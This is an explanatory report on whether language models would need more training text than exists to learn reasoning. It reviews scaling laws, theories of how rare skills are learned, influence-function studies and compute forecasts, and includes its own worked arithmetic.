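# Would language models need more text than exists to learn to reason?

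## What is the claim that reasoning needs more text than exists?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on a large collection of writing, called the corpus, by adjusting the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions of the next word. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. Nobody writes rules of grammar, arithmetic or logic into the program. If it learns any of these, it does so because they help it predict the next word.

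One doubt about this procedure is that there may not be enough text. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after OpenAI announced GPT-3, listed several reasons why pretraining might never have produced intelligence. One was that learning subtle things such as logical reasoning "might require more text than exists". Reasoning affects only a few words on an ordinary page, so a model might have to read an impossible amount of writing before that effect stood out from the noise. The doubt compares how much text a model needs with how much exists. To see where an estimate of the amount needed could come from, one has to know how researchers score the model's guesses.

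### How researchers score prediction

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are common words and fragments of words. A token averages about 4 bytes of plain text, or 0.7 to 0.8 of an English word. For example, the WebText2 corpus used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) holds 96 gigabytes of text, which comes to 16.2 billion words or 22.9 billion tokens.

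At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was one half, the score is 1 bit using logarithms to base 2, or 0.69 nats using natural logarithms. If it was one tenth, the score is 3.32 bits, or 2.30 nats. The loss is the average of these scores over a large body of text, and lower is better. Researchers also report the loss as perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would give the same loss, so a loss of 3.32 bits is a perplexity of 10.

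The loss cannot fall to zero, because even a perfect predictor can't know which of several sensible words a writer will pick. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits the loss into two parts. The irreducible loss is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, and it estimates the randomness of the text itself. The reducible loss is how much higher the model's loss is than the perfect predictor's. Anything a model has yet to learn about logic must be part of the reducible loss.

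A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives the loss as a function of the model's size, the amount of text or the computing power. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens and found that the loss fell as a power law in each quantity when the others were plentiful. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. The exponent for text was 0.095, slightly larger than the one for parameters, so halving the loss by adding text alone would take nearly 1,500 times as much text (own arithmetic, ignoring the floor below which the loss cannot fall).

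The form now in common use is one that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022, often under the name of their model, Chinchilla:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. According to *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024), E is the loss of an ideal model, A/N^a is the error from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the error from training on a limited sample of text. The worry about running out of text concerns the last term, B/D^b. Making it k times smaller takes k^(1/b) times as much text, so if b were 0.3, a tenfold cut would take about 2,000 times as much (own arithmetic).

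Training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must therefore train on less text, and training is compute-optimal when the split between model size and text gives the lowest loss. In *ArchSpace* (2026), a recent small-scale example, the best model in one family at 10^18 FLOP had 93 million parameters and trained on 1.48 billion tokens. With a hundred times the compute, the best model had 1.21 billion parameters and trained on 12.0 billion tokens, about eight times as much text, and the loss fell from 3.47 to 2.71. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that the text required grows only as the 0.27th power of compute, which would be about three and a half times as much text for the same step (own arithmetic). GPT-3 followed this older advice and trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter, as *Language models scale reliably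 with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) tabulates. So when Gwern wrote, training seemed to need less text than it has seemed to need since.

### Why reasoning would come last

Gwern starts by observing that human writing is full of the results of thought, such as conclusions that follow from premises and stories in which the dead stay dead. A model that predicts such writing perfectly would have to reproduce whatever produced it. But a model in training makes the easy improvements first. Gwern describes their order as a series of falling loss values, measured per character so that they don't depend on how the text is split into tokens.

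| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has picked up |
|---|---|
| 8 | nothing; every possible byte is equally likely |
| about 5 | how often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | spelling, punctuation, plurals |
| just under 3 | which words tend to appear near each other |
| about 2 | enough word order for sentences to begin making sense |
| 1 to 2 | passages that sound human for a few sentences |
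| about 0.7 | prediction as good as a person's |

Gwern warns in a note that the figures are only illustrative and come from his experience with small character-by-character models. The human figure is also imprecise. In Claude Shannon's 1951 experiment, people guessed upcoming characters, and the summary Gwern quotes puts the result between 0.6 and 1.3 bits.

The general shape is nevertheless easy to find in real training runs. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that the loss of Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, was 3.15 after the first billion tokens and 1.85 after 270 billion. A program guessing evenly among the 50,257 tokens of Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats. If Megatron-Turing NLG started near that, most of its improvement came in the first half a percent of its training (own arithmetic).

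The last errors a language model learns to avoid add few bits to its loss but can greatly affect meaning. Gwern's example is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she", or wrongly "he", likes sweet things. Any human reader would notice the mistake, yet a model that always chose the right pronoun would beat one that guessed at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. A random guess between two pronouns adds one bit, which is about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters (own arithmetic). He estimates that other failures, such as a character who is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, or an argument that strays from its conclusion, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. He concludes that the last bits are the "deepest" because only the cases that require understanding are left by then.

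Some experimental support for this comes from image models. Henighan and colleagues trained models to generate images and then trained them further to classify images. Classification kept improving with model size even where the loss on generation had nearly levelled off at its minimum possible value. The last small reductions in loss therefore reflected something useful for classification, although recognising objects in tiny images is quite different from following an argument.

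A more recent theory, presented by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), makes the order of learning precise. The correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows, while sampling noise in a corpus of P tokens shrinks only as one over the square root of P. A model can therefore use a token n places back only once the corpus is large enough for the correlation at that distance to rise above the noise, and the size required grows as a power of n. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted the slope of the loss curve from two measured properties of a corpus (how fast the correlations fade, and how much each additional token of context helps). The predictions matched small models trained from scratch on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. So thresholds of the kind Gwern worried about do exist,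 at least for distance. But linking distant tokens, such as a pronoun and its noun, need not involve reasoning, and the theory gives no number of tokens at which inference becomes learnable.

### Four doubts, and a verdict

Gwern found the argument for pretraining logically sound but unconvincing. It reminded him of algorithms that provably solve every problem but would need a computer larger than the universe. He gave four ways the argument could fail in practice, each corresponding to a different part of the formula above.

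- There may be too little text. He speaks of "countless petabytes" before subtle factors give enough signal. B/D^b would then still be too large when D is everything ever written.
- The models may be too small to absorb more than the surface, and may need to grow by some absurd factor (he says 100 orders of magnitude). Here the trouble is A/N^a, and more text would not cure it.
- The architecture may be wrong. Abstraction might need a different design altogether, and existing models would level off at a poor loss. The fitted E would then describe a limit of the model and would lie above the true randomness of language.
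- Training may work and go on working, but spend itself on surface facts. The loss keeps falling as the model soaks up names and phrases, and no reasoning ever appears. The formula cannot show this at all, because it tracks only the total.

Only one of these four is about the supply of text. They are hard to tell apart by a model's performance, because under any of them we would expect a model trained on 300 billion tokens to still be unable to reason.

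After seeing GPT-3, he concluded that "it would've worked fine". He thought even the older recurrent networks would probably have been enough, but nobody had been willing to pay for the compute and the data. The evidence was GPT-3's ability to take up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the model, reports that it could unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic, but struggled on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. That task is rather close to logical reasoning, so his verdict was premature on the specific doubt about logic.

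It also came without a theory. Gwern asks whether anyone had made a numerical prediction of where these abilities would appear, and answers, "Not that I know of." He gives the same answer to whether anyone can say what the next models will learn.

### Did GPT-3 halve the loss?

Gwern does offer one numerical comparison. He writes that GPT-2 had a loss of about 3.3 on its WebText corpus and that GPT-3 "halved that loss" to about 1.73. He then asks what another 30% drop would bring, if a 50% drop brought so many new abilities. The 3.3 figure is the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10, so it is in bits. The 1.73 figure comes from a formula in Brown and colleagues' paper, 2.57 × C^−0.048, where C is training compute in petaflop-days (GPT-3 took 3,640).

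Brown and colleagues plot cross-entropy validation loss. Henighan and colleagues, a group that included Brown, clarify the unit by restating the same GPT-3 curve as (C/3.47×10^8)^−0.048, with the loss in nats per token. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats is 2.50 bits, about a quarter lower than GPT-2's 3.32 bits (own arithmetic). The comparison is not exact, because GPT-3's loss was measured on a held-out part of its own training mixture and GPT-2's on WebText.

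If anything, the correction strengthens Gwern's case. All the new abilities he admired came with a smaller change in loss than he supposed. The next step he imagined was a thousandfold increase in compute that would take the loss to 1.24. With both figures in nats, that is a 28% fall from GPT-3, which is slightly larger than the previous fall, whereas his numbers made it much smaller. However, the formula has no floor, so the loss it predicts keeps falling towards zero as compute grows. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) instead fits compute curves with a constant added for the irreducible loss. Henighan and colleagues said in 2020 that they could not yet estimate that constant for language.

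The human estimate of 0.7 bits per character also has to be converted before it can be compared with GPT-3's loss. At WebText2's 4.2 bytes per token, it comes to 2.9 bits per token, and GPT-3's 2.5 is already lower (own arithmetic, and rough, since the texts differ and the human figure is uncertain). This doesn't mean that GPT-3 understood text better than people do. A model that has stored a good part of the web can save bits on names and boilerplate that no human guesser would know, and those savings can hide a failure to reason when the loss is averaged. Gwern's thought experiment requires the model to predict as well as a person on every string, not just on average. That condition is much harder to dismiss, but nobody can tell from a loss curve when a model has met it.

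### How far away is far enough?

The blogger nostalgebraist, who signs as nost (2021), took up this gap in *larger language models may disappoint you*, a draft from July 2021 that he published unfinished that November with a note that he no longer endorsed all of it. He agrees with the enthusiasts that loss will keep falling with more compute and data, that it may well fall to the limit set by the randomness of text, and that a model that captured every pattern in its corpus would have a large share of human abilities. But he does not accept that this will happen fast enough to matter. The scaling curves matter if a noticeably smarter model needs ten times the resources, but not if it needs 10^100 times. He also raises a worse possibility, that most of the abilities people care about depend on a final reduction in loss too small to distinguish from sampling noise on any test set of ordinary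 size.

Enthusiasts answered that GPT-3 was visibly smarter than GPT-2, so the useful part of the curve must be within reach. nost disputed the evidence. He pointed out that on most of the tasks in Brown and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model some 500 times smaller that had received further training on each task. He suggested that size might only have made existing abilities easier to elicit with a prompt. He added that prompting can also hide what a model knows, so the comparison does not settle the question either way. He predicted that larger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning and that little would come of them, and models released since have proved him wrong. But his objection does not depend on that forecast. Showing that perfect prediction requires reasoning does not establish the loss at which reasoning starts or the number of tokens needed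 to reach it.

The phrase "more text than exists" combines three questions. The first is whether text alone can teach a model to reason. Gwern and nostalgebraist both say it can in the limit, and a model that levelled off permanently, whatever its size and corpus, would be evidence against their view. The second is how much text this takes. The answer would be a data threshold, the number of training tokens at which a model first shows a given ability on a stated test, and it may differ by test, model size and corpus. The third is whether that much text exists, which requires comparing the threshold with a count of usable writing. Gwern mentioned petabytes of text when expressing doubt, and one petabyte of plain text is about 250 trillion tokens, some 800 times what GPT-3 trained on (own arithmetic).

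## How weak is the signal for reasoning in ordinary text?

How much text a model needs depends on how often reasoning would help it predict the next token. A skill's frequency, p, is the share of tokens on which it helps. If the skill lowers the loss on each of those tokens by d nats, learning it lowers the average loss by p × d. For example, a skill that helps on one token in a hundred million (p = 10^-8), by 1 nat each time, lowers the average loss by 10^-8 nats, which is far too little to see on a loss curve. A test set of 10 million tokens would contain, on average, only 0.1 tokens on which the skill helps.

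Training, however, adjusts the parameters a little after every batch of text rather than working from the average loss. A corpus of D tokens contains p × D occasions on which the skill would have helped. At the same p, ten trillion tokens contain 100,000 of them. Whether that is enough depends on how the parameters change between those occasions.

### Two estimates of the text needed

Under the optimistic assumption that a model needs a fixed number k of occasions and the rest of the text does no harm, it needs D = k/p tokens. With p = 10^-8 and k = 10^5, D is 10^13 tokens, or about 40 terabytes of plain text.

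Something close to this holds for the meaning of a single rare word. For each token, a model stores a list of numbers called an embedding. *TIDE* (2026) derives a bound, proportional to the token's frequency, on how much training signal an embedding accumulates. A token with a frequency of 8.3 × 10^-9 receives at most a hundred-thousandth of the signal of a token that makes up one in 120 tokens. The model therefore learns the rare token slowly, but ten times as much text still provides ten times as much signal.

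A skill such as following an argument probably has no parameters to itself. For each token it processes in training, the software computes a gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust every parameter to make that token more likely. Some particular direction would improve the skill. Each token that calls for the skill pushes the parameters that way by an amount s. Every other token also pushes them along the same line, forwards or backwards at random, by a typical amount σ. After D tokens the useful pushes add up to pDs. The random ones mostly cancel, and what is left of them grows only as σ√D. The signal overtakes the noise when

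$$D > \left(\frac{\sigma}{s\,p}\right)^2$$

If one useful push is as large as one random push, the model needs 1/p² tokens of text. For p = 10^-8, that is 10^16 tokens, or 40 petabytes, which is more than the whole web.

| Skill frequency p | Tokens needed if 100,000 occasions suffice (k/p) | Tokens needed to overcome noise (1/p²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 10^9 | 10^8 |
| 10^-5 | 10^10 | 10^10 |
| 10^-6 | 10^11 | 10^12 |
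| 10^-7 | 10^12 | 10^14 |
| 10^-8 | 10^13 | 10^16 |
| 10^-9 | 10^14 | 10^18 |

A model has to meet both requirements, so the larger number in each row applies. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, and noise would have kept it from learning any skill rarer than about one token in 550,000. This estimate and the table's figures are this report's own calculations.

This toy model treats a skill as one fixed direction and assumes that the random pushes are independent and that nothing changes as the model improves. It still helps show what would have to be true for Gwern's doubt to hold. His upper limit for how much a lapse in logic adds to the loss is a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. At that limit, if each occasion saved 1 nat, p would be about 3 × 10^-4, and under half a billion tokens would be enough by either estimate (own arithmetic). So the strong form of the worry holds only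 if the skill is far rarer than his limit implies and noise dominates. If the text required grows only as 1/p, rare skills take a lot of text, but most can still be learned.

### Skills in order of frequency

The k/p rule is part of a well-known theory of why scaling laws exist. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) try to explain why the loss falls smoothly as models grow, yet particular abilities often appear quite suddenly. They propose that knowledge and skills come in indivisible pieces, called quanta, and that a network either has a given piece or lacks it. Networks learn the pieces in order of how often they are useful, and the theory assumes that these frequencies follow a power law.

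Number the skills i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, from most to least frequently useful. The assumed frequency of skill i is

$$p_i = \frac{i^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to one. Suppose that each token depends on only one skill and that every skill saves the same d nats. A model that has the first n skills still loses d nats on each token that needs a later one, so its reducible loss is

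$$L_n - L_\infty = d\sum_{i>n} p_i \approx \frac{d}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

This is a smooth power law, even though each skill is learned all at once. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and the loss falls as N^-α. For text, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a skill once the corpus contains at least k examples of it. The rarest skill learned then has a frequency of k/D, so n grows as (D/k)^(1/(α+1)) and the loss falls as D^(-α/(α+1)). They note that an earlier model by Marcus Hutter is similar but requires only one example. With k = 1, a skill at p = 10^-8 would need only 100 million tokens.

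To check that the mechanism can work, they built a dataset of 500 small puzzles. In each puzzle, the network received 100 bits and had to decide whether a particular three of them contained an odd or even number of ones. The three bits depended on the puzzle, and the network had to discover them. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law, so some came up much more often than others. The loss on any one puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped. These drops came at different times, roughly from the most frequent puzzle to the least, so the average loss fell smoothly.

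Evidence from language models is thinner. Michaud and colleagues examined seven models from Pythia, an open family trained on about 300 billion tokens, and found α ≈ 0.083 for the first six (the seventh did not fit). They then took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model, with 19 million parameters, predicted confidently, and grouped those with similar gradients, hoping that each group would correspond to one skill. Many groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continued a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off with a slope of about -1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more, while the theory predicted -1.08. Since the method used only tokens that the smallest model already got right, it can't have found the rare, difficult skills that Gwern was worried about.

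If the theory held even for very rare skills, a skill with p = 10^-8 would be about the 2.3 millionth most frequent. A model that had learned it and every more frequent skill would still have more than a quarter of the reducible loss left (own arithmetic from α = 0.083). Rare skills would therefore matter a great deal together, though no single one would make a visible difference.

The theory has several weak points, most of which Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes, which could mean that many skills contribute to one prediction or that learning is gradual. Skills may also depend on each other. A model can hardly learn to check a proof before it can read the notation, so the frequency of proof-checking in the text would not be enough to predict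 when the model learns it. And the threshold k may differ between skills.

The theory also makes the exponent for text smaller than the one for parameters, but Kaplan and colleagues measured a larger one. Their parameter exponent of 0.076 implies 0.071 for text (own arithmetic), and they measured 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for training steps. The theory predicts the parameter exponent accurately but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls over training. The paper offers an alternative, the Domino model, in which the two exponents are equal.

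The direction of this error is reassuring about noise. If the text needed for each skill grew as 1/p² instead of 1/p, the exponent for text would halve to about 0.035, and the prediction would be further from what Kaplan and colleagues observed (own arithmetic). This evidence is weak, because their largest corpus had 23 billion tokens, and under the table's assumptions noise becomes the tighter limit only at about 10 billion.

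In the blog post *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge argues that scaling laws are primarily a property of the dataset, provided the architecture is general enough. He calls his argument "pretty uncertain". If he is right, p depends on the corpus, and developers can raise it by filtering the text.

### Does other text erase rare skills?

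Michaud and colleagues' theory does not account for forgetting. In a real training run, the text between two occasions to learn a skill changes the same parameters, and may undo what the model gained from the first before it reaches the second. If the model forgets as fast as it learns, it stops improving, and more text of the same kind does not help.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, tested this by planting new tasks in ordinary text. They trained models from the open OLMo family, with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted three-token strings into this text, each made up of two arbitrary tokens and an answer. In one task, the answer depended on a hidden ranking of 100 tokens. In the other, the tokens stood for numbers that the model had to add on a scale that wraps around, like hours on a clock. Each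 task had 10,000 possible strings, and they held back half of them for testing, so a model could pass only by working out the rule. At the lowest frequency, they inserted one string every ten batches (2.4 × 10^-8 per token), or about 5,000 insertions over a full run of 50,000 batches (own arithmetic).

The larger models learned tasks at much lower frequencies than the smaller ones. Each model also learned the ranking task sooner when the task appeared more often. On the addition task, only larger models trained on it often progressed from memorising the training strings to solving new ones.

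In another experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the total number of strings fixed and changed only their spacing. Some models received one string in every batch, others received 100 strings in every hundredth batch, and the rest had spacings in between. Models did worse as the gaps widened. Both estimates above imply that spacing should make no difference, so this result suggests that the models forgot during the gaps.

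They also measured the interference itself, by comparing the gradient from each batch with the direction that would most improve the ranking task. A score of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model size | What they compared with the task's direction | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | whole batch containing the task | 0.08 ± 0.02 |
| 1 billion parameters | ordinary text only | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |
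| 300 million parameters | whole batch containing the task | 0.04 ± 0.04 |
| 20 million parameters | ordinary text only | 0.10 ± 0.09 |

In the smallest of these models, ordinary text happened to push along the task's direction about as strongly as the task itself did in the largest model, and the push varied widely from batch to batch. In the billion-parameter model, ordinary text had almost no effect on average.

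These figures allow a rough check of the assumption that a useful push is no larger than a random one. A batch held about 4.2 million tokens, and 100 strings in it produced a similarity of 0.08, against random variation of about 0.02. If random pushes add up as they do in the toy model, each string pushed about 80 times as hard as a typical token of other text. At p = 10^-8, the text needed to overcome noise would then fall from 10^16 tokens to about 1.5 × 10^12, less than the 10^13 needed to collect 100,000 occasions (own arithmetic).

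That estimate is favourable because Huang and colleagues took these measurements on the neurons that reacted most strongly to the task, and a strange three-token string is easier to tell apart from prose than a subtle inference is. They also chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text, and they caution that extremely rare tasks may behave differently. Even so, the noise term depends heavily on model size, so someone who studied only small models would have had good reason to think that rare skills could not be learned.

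They attribute this to features competing for limited room in the network. In a simplified mathematical version, a network of limited width learns many tasks at once and keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature matters to it. A rare feature survives only if its utility exceeds that of the least useful common feature the network holds. Otherwise, training on common tasks keeps overwriting it, however long training lasts. In a wider network, the common tasks run out of useful features to add, so their gradients weaken and the network retains the rare feature.

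This may not fully carry over to language. In the simplified version, each answer follows exactly from the input, so a network can learn the common tasks completely and their gradients fall to zero. Real text contains names and word choices that can't be foreseen, so even a perfect predictor would keep receiving random gradients from them. Michaud and colleagues found that the Pythia models predicted most tokens almost perfectly, and that tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits made up most of the average loss. A token that a model already predicts with near certainty produces almost no gradient. These measurements therefore suggest that the noise obscuring a rare skill's signal comes largely from a minority of surprising tokens.

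Some failures to learn a rare skill occur because the model is too small (the A/N^a term in the loss formula), not because it was trained on too little text (the B/D^b term).

### Which pages teach a model to calculate?

Nobody can simply count the tokens that call for reasoning. Huang and colleagues planted artificial tasks because a natural task appears in so many different wordings that its frequency is hard to measure. But researchers can start with a model that already reasons a little and try to identify which documents contributed to that ability.

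Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how individual training documents affected the answers of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate from gradients how much a document raised or lowered the probability of a given answer. Measuring the effect directly, by deleting a document and retraining the model to see whether its answer changes, would take too much compute for millions of documents. As a check, they removed the highest-scoring documents from a smaller training set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

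The researchers scored 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) against 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions for each model. A typical factual question asked for the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations.

For each factual question, the models relied on a largely separate set of documents, and the answer often appeared in the 500 most influential ones (for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger). The answers to reasoning questions almost never appeared in the most influential documents, even when they occurred elsewhere in the sample. A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others, and many of the influential documents showed the procedure, in a formula or in code, with different numbers. Each document also had less influence than in the factual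 case, so the models seem to have drawn a little from many documents.

This makes the supply problem easier for reasoning than it first appears. A page that works out the slope of one line gives a model a chance to learn how to work out any slope, whereas a page about the height of Everest doesn't help it learn the height of another mountain. The relevant p is therefore the frequency of the procedure, which is much higher than that of any particular problem.

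The findings also allow a crude guess at p for one school-level skill. For most slope questions, Ruis and colleagues found several documents with a worked procedure among the top 100. Two such documents in 5 million would be a share of 4 × 10^-7. Each document had 512 tokens, and if ten of those tokens depended on the procedure, p would be about 8 × 10^-9 (own arithmetic, and the ten is a guess). The true figure is probably higher, since relevant pages may also lie outside the top 100. With p = 8 × 10^-9 and k = 10^5, the k/p rule gives about 13 trillion tokens, though the study doesn't show that a model needs 100,000 occasions to learn slopes.

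The study tested only simple tasks that the models could already do at least 80% of the time, and both models had received further training on following instructions before they wrote their answers. The shared influence held within a type of problem, so the study does not show that pages about slopes help with legal arguments. Ruis and colleagues also point to other research in which models reason better on kinds of problems that are common in their training data, which would be odd if they had learned one general method. The amount of text needed depends heavily on whether reasoning is one skill or thousands of narrow ones, each with its own small p. Code may help more broadly, since it was heavily overrepresented among the documents with the strongest influence on reasoning, although these included documents that made the right answer less likely.

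### Missing steps and mixed-in facts

A page that took careful thought to write may show little of that thought, because people write for readers who can fill in the gaps and usually publish the conclusion without the false starts. For example, one of Ruis and colleagues' questions is to calculate (7 - 4) × 7. If a text gives only the answer, 21, a model has to subtract and multiply within a single prediction. If the 3 appears first, the model can learn from two predictions that each take one step.

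In the bit puzzles, the search grows quickly with the number of hidden steps. There are 161,700 ways to choose three bits out of 100, and a network that sees only the final answer gets no credit for finding one or two of the right ones. With ten hidden bits, there are about 17 trillion combinations. But if the text gave a running result after each bit, the network would have to find only one new bit at a time, from at most 100 candidates (own arithmetic). These numbers measure the size of the search, not the number of examples required, but they suggest that k could be enormous for long arguments with the middle left out and moderate for the same arguments written in full. Developers can therefore gain a lot by having a model fill in the missing steps.

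The other obstacle is that writing mixes reasoning with facts. A worked chemistry problem contains a chain of inference, but also the names of compounds, the value of a constant and the conventions of a particular textbook. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting all of these, so reasoning earns only part of the reward. Many of the facts are useful more often than any one kind of inference, so on Michaud and colleagues' theory a model learns them first, and on Huang and colleagues' account a small model may then have no capacity left for inference. Even if a developer only wants a model to reason, many of its parameters and much of its training text still go towards memorizing facts.

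## What thresholds did forecasters predict?

Nobody knows how frequently reasoning appears in text, so the amount of text needed to learn it can't be estimated from that frequency. Forecasters instead extended the curves that relate loss to text and compute, then guessed how low the loss would have to be for some ability to appear. None of them forecast logical reasoning on its own. Their thresholds are for the end of useful learning, near-perfect test scores, or AI that transforms the economy, and they range from a trillion tokens to several quintillion.

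### A limit near a trillion tokens

The earliest threshold came from a contradiction between two formulas. Kaplan and colleagues found that when developers divide compute optimally between model size and text, the loss falls as compute to the power -0.050, while the amount of text used grows only as compute to the power 0.26. They also measured the lowest loss a model can reach on a fixed amount of text. Under that second formula, text growing this slowly lets the loss fall no faster than compute to the power -0.03. The first curve is steeper, so it must eventually drop below the lowest loss that the second formula allows.

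"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) placed the point where its formulas for compute and data contradict each other at about 10^4 petaflop-days (9 × 10^23 FLOP), a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. It warned that these numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The simplest interpretation was that the formulas stop working at or before that point. The paper also conjectured that a model at that point would have extracted all the reliable information in natural language, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the randomness of text. If so, more text would not help a model that had not learned to reason by a trillion tokens.

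The conjecture has not held up. GPT-3, which came out a few months later, already used about a third of that compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula removed the contradiction, because it implies that text should grow about as fast as model size to make the best use of compute. Their constants put the irreducible loss at 1.69 nats, close to Kaplan and colleagues' guess, although the two groups used different corpora. Yet by the same constants, a model with a trillion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would still have a loss of about 1.90 (own arithmetic). So Kaplan and colleagues may have been right about the irreducible loss but wrong to expect models to reach it so soon. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and the extra text still helped.

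### Extending GPT-3's test scores

Lukas Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, tried to relate a model's loss to its performance on tasks. Brown and colleagues had tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on 11 categories of task. Finnveden rescaled the scores in each category so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best possible result, and plotted them against the logarithm of the loss. He extended each trend with both a straight line and an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top. To convert loss into compute, he used Kaplan and colleagues' formula relating loss to model size and amount of text, since he expected it to remain accurate beyond the crossing.

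Near-optimal scores seemed to him to require at least 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute, or around 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to 1 million times would be enough. With the constants he used, 1,000 times the compute corresponds to about 6 trillion tokens, and 100,000 to 1 million times corresponds to between 40 and 100 trillion (own arithmetic). He knew of slightly more than a trillion tokens in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and expected developers could find at least ten times as much with good enough reason.

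The only test Finnveden could not extrapolate was ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another and is the test most relevant to Gwern's doubt. Only the largest GPT-3 had begun to do better than guessing, so there was no trend to extend. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words had also stayed flat in the small models before rising quickly. Finnveden thought this happened because the tasks are narrow and become easy once a model has found the trick, and he concluded that sudden jumps were less likely on broad abilities. If reasoning is more like arithmetic than like general knowledge, a smooth average over many tests would be little help in predicting when models will learn it.

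On the tests he did extrapolate, the trend still held about two and a half years later. GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Its average score on the four benchmarks with comparable results was on the trend, which had by then been refitted to newer scaling laws and one more model. It did better than expected on school science questions and worse on working out what pronouns refer to and on reading passages that call for arithmetic.

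### A brain's worth of training

Ajeya Cotra's draft report on biological anchors, also from 2020, starts from the human brain instead of test scores. It estimates the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Her main calculation, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Biological Anchors* (2022), assumes a model that performs 10^16 operations per second, which gives it about 10^15 parameters. She then used scaling laws from past machine-learning projects to estimate that training such a model would take H × 10^30 FLOP.

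H is the horizon length, the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse, measured in seconds of human experience. In next-token prediction, every token provides this feedback, and Finnveden estimates that a person takes about a quarter of a second to process one. For a skill such as running a company, the feedback might take months. Cotra was unsure which case applied, so she gave weight to several horizons and to other biological comparisons. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, summarised her estimates in 2022.

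| What the estimate assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| As much computation as one brain performs by age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
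| As much computation as all nervous systems in evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

She reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all of these are much too low.

With a horizon of one second, Cotra's figures of 10^30 FLOP at 10^16 FLOP per second imply 10^14 seconds of material, or about three million years. She assumed that people read three or four words a second, which makes this roughly 450 trillion tokens, or nearly two petabytes of text (this report's arithmetic, ignoring the extra computation that learning takes). A horizon of several days would multiply this by hundreds of thousands, to more text than any library could supply. Gwern's doubt would then be correct, but only if a model had to learn long tasks entirely from feedback that arrives every few days. A model that gets most of its skill from next-token prediction might need only a little practice on the long tasks themselves.

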